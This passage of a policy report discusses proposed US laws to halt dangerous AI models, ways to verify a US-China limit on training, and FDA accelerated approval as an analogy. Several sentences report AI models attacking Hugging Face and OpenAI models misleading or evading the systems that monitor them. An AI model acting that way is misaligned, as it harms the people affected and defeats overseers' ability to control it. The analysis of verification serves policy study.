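Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that a company would still be liable for harm it caused even if it had followed the rules.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A hypothetical company that needs 60 days to build a new model with the help of its latest one could complete about six cycles a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. Even if AI cut the building time to a single day, the 90-day wait would allow only four cycles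 a year.

The wait limits how often a company can complete a cycle but not how much the models improve each time. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Because the rule covers only a "significantly" more capable model, a company might make several small improvements and claim that none counted. The power to extend the wait would help only if the agency noticed the danger in time.

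The fifth part could stop a company for longest. CyberScoop reports that Amodei considered slowing development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking training until safeguards catch up. He preferred the second because it rewards a company for making its technology safer. A company that met the safety standard sooner could resume training sooner. But someone would have to set the standard and judge whether the company had met it, and Amodei suggested that Congress could give that job to a federal standards centre.

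### Altman's essay and OpenAI's change of position

On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if they could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with its ability to monitor the model.

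Altman and Brockman wrote about shared standards for developers but named no regulator to enforce them. They conceded that interpreting the standards would take some judgement, so it matters who would interpret them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

By then, OpenAI had also changed its position on state laws. In September it called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile commentary from Malone News. One possible reason appears in the November essay, where OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost". A company in that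 position could benefit from a law that checks its competitors. This is the clearest sign that verification helped win over a former opponent, though the Hugging Face attack and public alarm also put pressure on OpenAI.

### Bills in Congress

By the end of November, members of Congress had proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had also sent them its own draft bill.

| Proposal | Who would check | What could stop a model |
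|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, paid by the companies | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, before release | Refusal to take part in the tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A shutdown order, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring it |
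| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until the agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June discussion draft. Its emergency orders could cover development and internal use as well as release, but only if a model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory review and finds a gap in the bill. An auditor who sees an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, but nobody has to decide before each release whether to block the model.

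The American AI Security Act would require that decision. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the company could release it if the government missed the deadline. The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing a condition of release for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

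Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for government action. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal agency would have to go to a judge to halt a model, so the Commerce Department couldn't have suspended Fable 5 on its own in June. It might also have struggled to convince a judge that a bypass that exposed several known kinds of flaw threatened harm on that scale.

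The draft would also override some state laws, including rules on outside audits, whereas Amodei's November essay proposed letting states adopt stricter ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the draft reflected the framework the company had promoted since June and would let the government block dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would lobby for it, because the draft was the only federal bill the company had backed. He called for someone to write the strong bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it, and said its support would change his mind.

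Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the superintelligence ban, think slowing down isn't enough. Their bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. Existing models have done both, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the bill combined these criteria with the others. An even broader proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and to get federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

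### Objections to a power to block

Some opponents object that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker paraphrases an X post by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, as saying that incumbents with armies of lawyers would write the rules and "close the club behind them". Malone News compares the AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers of 1906, who accepted federal inspection, got taxpayers to fund it and saw the requirements extended to smaller rivals. Many of the AI proposals would exempt small developers. The Kill Switch Act, for example, applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. That protects startups, but not a competitor that grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

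Advocates of a halt fear a different kind of capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think a review would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". More frequent audits wouldn't address their objection, because they doubt the tests themselves.

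Other critics distrust the officials who would hold the power. Le Pogam complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the people who could switch it off. Amodei had addressed this in June, when he asked for the power to cover only four kinds of risk and for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's draft includes one such protection by requiring a judge's approval, but this takes time, and the evidence may be hard to explain in court. Sexton replies that the White House already has an informal veto, as the Fable 5 order showed, so a law with clear criteria would limit officials more than the current arrangement does.

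Sexton would consider giving the decision to private auditors, partly to protect it from political pressure. But companies would pay the auditors, as they do under the White House Accord. Anthropic's draft would forbid tying auditors' pay to their findings, but auditors would still want to be rehired unless the government assigned them to companies.

Delay is a reasonable concern, because companies release new models every few months and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The American AI Security Act limits a review to 60 days, but an agency with too few staff to meet that deadline would approve models by default. CAISI, which might run such reviews under another law, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year. People who fear delay and people who fear careless reviews could both support the increase, since it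 would make reviews faster and better.

President Trump objects that strict rules, like a slowdown, could let China catch up. Amodei again responds by proposing tighter export controls. A law would at least bind each company's American rivals, though not Chinese developers.

Trump can also veto a bill. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), so better auditing is unlikely to satisfy him.

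Some Republicans may be open to a bargain, but its supporters already disagree about the terms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Developers and advocates disagree much more about whether a federal law should replace the states' laws, and about who should be able to stop a model after a bad audit.

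## The United States and China: checking an agreement to limit AI

Neither American nor Chinese law binds AI developers in the other country. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they hadn't agreed to limit the training or release of any model. Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance with such a limit. Most of the checks that governments could use now require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Most of the checks that would reveal less to the other country still need years of work.

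### What the two governments have agreed

In September, during trade talks in the United States, the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments said the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Exchanging views does not require either country to change how its companies train or release models.

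Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so the channel would not have helped during that week.

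The talks may become more specific. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than exchanging practices because it would create a duty that someone could check.

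Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) summarises the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November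 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. An inspector would first need to know which actions count as "major" and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

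### Why neither government has accepted a pause

The Trump administration's main reason is that it wants to stay ahead. Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has said "whoever wins SI wins", and that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would seem to include an international inspectorate.

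China's government has been less direct about a pause. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and calls for a "fair and equitable" system. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that China's commerce ministry calls American rules on chips and computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. A government with that view would probably see an American proposal to pause as another attempt to keep China behind.

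The United States gave it a new reason three days before the Shenzhen meeting, with a rule that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries.

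Some researchers want both countries to stop and think verification could make this possible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out the fullest proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else did. They argue that each country therefore needs assurance that nobody is running a secret project.

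Good verification would ease the fear of cheating, but each government would still care whether a limit left it ahead or behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months. China would have reason to refuse a deal in which both countries stopped where they are, because the United States would keep that lead. If both instead had to train new models below the same low ceiling, China could catch up, which would give the United States reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would probably end in human extinction.

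### What a hidden training run would need

A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a country breaks an agreement by secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations. Its chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but they spend part of the time waiting for data and average 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes

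10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, together they use about 45 megawatts. A country could instead spread the run over a year, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

These numbers are large for a secret project but small for the AI industry, which is now building gigawatt data centres. The hidden run would use less than 5% of the power of one such site, so the easiest place to hide it may be inside a data centre that everyone already knows about.

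### The proposed checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two countries could check that each is keeping to a limit on training. The countries would find the chips, rule out sites that couldn't support a large run, and check what the remaining sites were computing. Whistleblowers and interviews could help at every stage. The draft treaty also includes monitoring power use as a way to find chips.

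| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Chips that disappear from a declared site or never arrive | Smuggled chips, and older ones that nobody declared | Inspectors could start counting now; secure tracking devices need more work |
| Looking for high power use | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and forbidden work at declared ones | Usable now, but unreliable alone |
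| Inspections | Missing or extra chips, and altered equipment | What the chips compute, unless inspectors get further access | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Classifying what chips compute | Training disguised as ordinary use | Training disguised well enough to fool the classifier | Limits on data links are nearly ready; most other methods are not |
| Protected monitoring hardware | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Chips without the hardware, and successful tampering | One version might take up to two years to design and test |
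| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, false records and forbidden research | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Usable now, if staff have protection |

**Counting and tracking chips.** Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to count. Inspectors would compare what each country declares with sales records and with what they find on site, then install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The count has to be very accurate, because if a country had two million chips, the 32,000 needed for the hidden run would be only 1.6%.

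Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place, so the method depends on protecting the key from tampering.

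Members of the US Congress want a similar feature on chips that China is allowed to buy, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. That would let the United States track its exports, but not the chips that China makes itself. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it can buy because it is trying to develop its own. An agreement would therefore need inspectors at both Chinese and American factories, and China would surely ask to track chips in the United States.

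**Looking for high power use.** A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs a large power supply and cooling equipment, which satellites and other intelligence sources may reveal. Either country can look for these without the other's permission. But a factory can also use 45 megawatts, and a site with its own generators won't appear in the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

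Inspectors have to visit often enough to catch a training run. If they visit once a year on a random date, they have about a 25% chance of arriving during a particular 90-day run. Four random visits raise the chance to 68%. The proposals combine visits with cameras and seals, which can cover the time in between. Even an inspector who arrives during the run may see only rows of working chips and be unable to tell what they are doing.

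**Classifying what chips compute.** Companies use the same kinds of chip to train models and to answer customers' questions. The operator of a data centre could log every job, and inspectors could check enough of the log to show that the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden training run. In 90 days, 100,000 chips like those in the example could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of the chips' time to rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the limit were 10²⁴, they would have to account for 99.7%.

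Inspectors could check the log by repeating some of the jobs. If a cheat had disguised the run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeated a random 1% of all logged jobs, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 300. But inspectors need a job's code and data to repeat it, so they would need a computing facility that both countries trust not to leak this information. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from its power use, which would reveal less, but a determined government could probably disguise its power use.

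Limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, which mostly send text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow only a slow connection to anything outside. Suppose that connection carries one megabyte, or about 250,000 tokens of text, a second. To train a model with a trillion weights, each group would have to send about two terabytes to share one full set of updates. That would take 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors would need access to the building to make sure nobody added a faster cable, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

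**Protected monitoring hardware.** A secure processor attached to each AI chip could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips it connects to. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that, once the work was funded, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each country would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a weakness in the design.

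**Whistleblowers and interviews.** A large project is hard to keep secret partly because many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of telling inspectors, the chance that at least one does is 87%. It falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each has only a 0.1% chance of telling. Severe punishment for informers would lower the chance that anyone tells, and so would AI that let a small team do the work of a large one.

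### How better training methods weaken the checks

Developers can split one training run among several sites. If the hidden run used seven, each would have about 4,600 chips and need 6.4 megawatts, which would be much harder to spot than 45 megawatts in one place. However, the chips would spend more time waiting for data from other sites. If that halved their average speed, the country would need 64,000 chips and 90 megawatts in total, and those tracking chips would have more missing ones to notice.

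Splitting a run between sites also makes declared sites harder to check. Suppose two data centres with 100,000 chips each leave 20% of their chips' time unexplained. Neither has enough unexplained time for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but together they do. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites.

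Limits on connections would also weaken. If developers learned to compress the updates a thousandfold without harming the model, the 23 days in the earlier example would shrink to 33 minutes. Developers could shorten the delay further by exchanging updates less often. The inspectors could respond by slowing the connection, but eventually it would be too slow for the site's legitimate customers.

More efficient training methods weaken the limit. If a country learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, it would need 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. Even if inspectors found the run, it wouldn't break a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below that limit.

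The draft treaty therefore sets a much lower limit and restricts research into better methods. The lower limit is harder to verify. A hidden run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 320 chips for 90 days and 450 kilowatts, so monitoring power use would be nearly useless and verification would depend on tracking chips. Research is even harder to check, because developing a new idea may take little more than a few people and a small computer. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

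### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Each state must reveal enough to convince the other that it is complying, but what it reveals may also make that state easier to attack. If convincing the other side takes more openness than a state can safely allow, the states reach no agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

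Suppose that each inspection has a 30% chance of catching a violation and reduces the host's security by one unit. The United States will sign only if the total chance of detection is at least 75%, which takes four inspections. China will accept a loss of at most three units. No number of inspections satisfies both countries, although neither intends to cheat.

In AI, the secrets are unusually close to what inspectors need to check. To confirm that a chip isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors may want to see the code it is running. That code might show how to train models with less computing power, and an inspector who took the method home would help the other country train more capable models under the same limit. Anthropic had a similar worry when it redacted METR's report. The chips may also be doing military or intelligence work. Knowing how a data centre protects its models would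 also make it easier to steal their weights or sabotage the site.

Engineers can try to reduce what each check reveals. A chip that reports its location need only give the general area. Monitoring hardware could report whether a job matched its declaration without showing the job. To test a finished model, both countries could approve a program in advance and run it in a sealed part of the chip, so testers would learn the result without seeing the model's weights. Nvidia's chips already have a basic form of this protection, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stop a well-resourced government. In the numerical example, a tool that halved the secrets lost in each inspection would reduce the total loss from four inspections to two units, and the countries could agree.

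They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine the secret material and report only whether it found a violation. Such a system would be hard to rely on, because some of OpenAI's models have recently misled or evaded the systems that monitor them, and each government would worry that the other had trained the inspecting AI to overlook certain violations.

Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. This is true for detecting violations, but it worsens the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because access reveals the secrets. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections than those that waited, but waiting would give training methods more time to advance beyond what the checks can detect.

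How much access a government accepts also depends on how much it fears the danger. Finke points out that states accepted international nuclear inspections partly because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. His analysis assumes that governments will come to see AI the same way. Scher and colleagues already see it that way, so they are willing to risk leaks. Trump dismisses such fears, so he has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Better monitoring hardware would only partly change that.

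### Two designs for an agreement

The draft treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow for a new model. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 such chips would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴.

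An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though it could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues wanted few parties to have a say in changes so that the council could act quickly when AI changed. But with two members and one vote each, a majority requires both, so each has a veto.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens to the limit when the members disagree. Suppose each member misjudges the danger 10% of the time, independently of the other. If the limit stays until both vote to raise it, they will raise it 1% of the time when it is still needed, and at least one will block the change 19% of the time when it is not. If the limit instead lapses unless both vote to renew it, a limit that is still needed will end 19% of the time, and one that is no longer needed will be renewed 1% of the time. The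 draft treaty is meant to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades, which fits the first rule better. A country that was behind might also vote to keep or end the limit for reasons unrelated to safety.

Finke's paper of July 2026 starts from a similar limit on computing power but focuses on how the agreement should end. He looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how one state can leave. He argues that this matters more for AI because limiting it means giving up large benefits, so governments may not sign unless they can see how they would get out.

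Finke considers several ways to end or relax a limit. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could buy chips and prepare their next models while they waited for it. The day after the limit ended might then be more dangerous than if there had never been one. Under the draft treaty, the limit would stay in place until scientists agreed that methods of aligning superintelligence work. He thinks a council of experts could judge this, but a government might weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment than losing control of AI. It would then feel it had given up a decision it wanted to make itself. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific technical problems. Its verdict would be easier to check, but solving the listed problems might not make AI safe.

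He recommends combining these ideas in a limit that holds for a fixed period. The parties would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. The limit would then rise in steps as developers met those conditions. Agreeing on the conditions later makes the deal easier to sign now, but it leaves the hardest argument for the end of the period, when a country that dislikes the proposed conditions may refuse to go on.

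A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, which it would have to explain. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time it took to complete the fastest-built frontier data centre so far. He worries mainly that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he wants members to have time to respond.

Four months' notice may be too short if the threat comes from a member of the agreement. If China or the United States had a data centre ready when it gave notice, it could start training as soon as the four months ended and have a new model 90 days later. The other country could keep pace only by matching the fastest data-centre construction on record. If construction took 12 months, the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site, it would start training eight months after its rival. Longer notice would reduce that gap, but a country that feared being trapped in the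 agreement would be less willing to sign, or more tempted to cheat instead of giving notice.

Finke doesn't assume that anyone could physically stop a country that broke the agreement. He expects reputation to be the main reason for complying, while the draft treaty adds sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Some researchers have proposed hardware that would stop a data centre from training models unless the other countries kept supplying a digital key. This hardware would make a violation much harder, but it would also let either government shut down the other's AI development during an unrelated crisis. Neither is likely to hand over that power while both describe AI as a race or a matter of national security.

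## Approval with promises attached in US drug regulation

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that AI models that might create security weaknesses should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. But since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on early evidence, without waiting for proof, on condition that the maker finishes another trial afterwards. Researchers have followed these drugs for decades, whereas governments have only months of experience with promises attached to AI models.

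The technology industry and others in the White House resisted Hassett's idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's June order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, three times the limit in the signed version. Görgen (2026) argues in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that even the draft had little in common with drug regulation, because it was voluntary and gave the testing to an intelligence agency.

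### How accelerated approval works

To get regular approval, a maker normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases and seem to improve on existing treatments. It lets the maker rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while patients are already taking the drug. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial shows a benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial doesn't.

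In 2020, the FDA approved Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, and that the FDA withdrew its approval for those patients on 30 September 2026. Doctors had been able to prescribe it to them for six years. The drug remains on sale for another use.

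### Aduhelm

The best-known dispute over accelerated approval concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In one of Biogen's two large trials, patients on a high dose declined somewhat more slowly, but in the other the drug showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked an outside advisory committee whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members said no, and one was uncertain.

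The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It reasoned that the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that less amyloid was reasonably likely to mean slower decline. Biogen had until 2030 to report results from a confirmatory trial. It later expected to finish the trial in October 2026, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *One third of accelerated approvals have delayed confirmatory trials*.

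Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and there is no sign that the promised trial changed the mind of anyone who had voted no. The advisers never voted on requiring the trial, because the FDA turned to amyloid as the basis for approval only after their meeting. But their objection was that Biogen hadn't shown the drug worked, and a trial due years later couldn't answer that before patients took a drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The advisers might have seen the promised trial differently if it had been a few months from finishing.

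Accelerated approval may have done more to persuade officials inside the FDA, because it let them approve the drug without concluding that it helped patients. If so, the lower standard of evidence persuaded them at least as much as the promise did.

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited Aduhelm's use far more than the FDA's condition did. In April 2022 it decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The trial therefore ended without showing whether the advisers had been right.

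The controversy led HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, to review 24 accelerated approvals. In January 2025, its report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* criticised the handling of three drugs, all of which the FDA had approved despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisers or both. Two had already left the market, and the third drug's confirmatory trial was late. Three drugs are too few to show that objectors are usually right.

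### How often makers kept their promises

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the HHS inspector general, covers 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre approved between 1992 and 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had promised trials unfinished, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Public insurers spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

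This count leaves out trials that had finished late, which may be why a study described in RAPS's *Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* found a higher share. The inspector general found that the FDA or the maker had withdrawn 13% of the 278 approvals. Half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021, so for most of the programme's history a maker had little reason to fear withdrawal.

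Even a trial that finishes on time may not show a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017, with more than five years of follow-up. (Aaron Kesselheim was one of the advisers who resigned over Aduhelm.) Trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the uses, or 43%. They showed neither for 19, and the other seven had no results yet. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, and 10 were withdrawn. At least nine of the converted uses therefore had no demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life.

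In many of these cases the FDA had accepted another surrogate. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among the cancer uses approved from 2013 to 2023. Only 19 relied on overall survival, while 21 relied on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse and seven on tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Someone who doubted that the original surrogate predicted survival has little reason to be reassured by another surrogate, though a defender of the FDA could reply that delaying a cancer's growth is worth something and that survival takes longer to measure.

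The FDA also loses leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. Edward Cliff explains in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency then has a harder time making the company finish further trials or withdrawing the drug. For drugs still under accelerated approval, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 during the study.

A failed trial doesn't prove that the early approval was a mistake. FDA officials quoted in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Under Review By US FDA* worried that "if 100% of them were able to confirm, then the bar's too high." If the FDA approved only drugs that were certain to succeed, some patients would die waiting for drugs that later proved to work.

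In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs under accelerated approval. About 17% took drugs for uses whose approval was later withdrawn, and fewer than half took drugs for uses with a proven survival benefit. The researchers estimated that early access still added about 76,000 years of life, or five months per patient on average, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. In *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found better outcomes for most of the drugs they studied, though most of this second team work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs.

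### Starting the trial before approval

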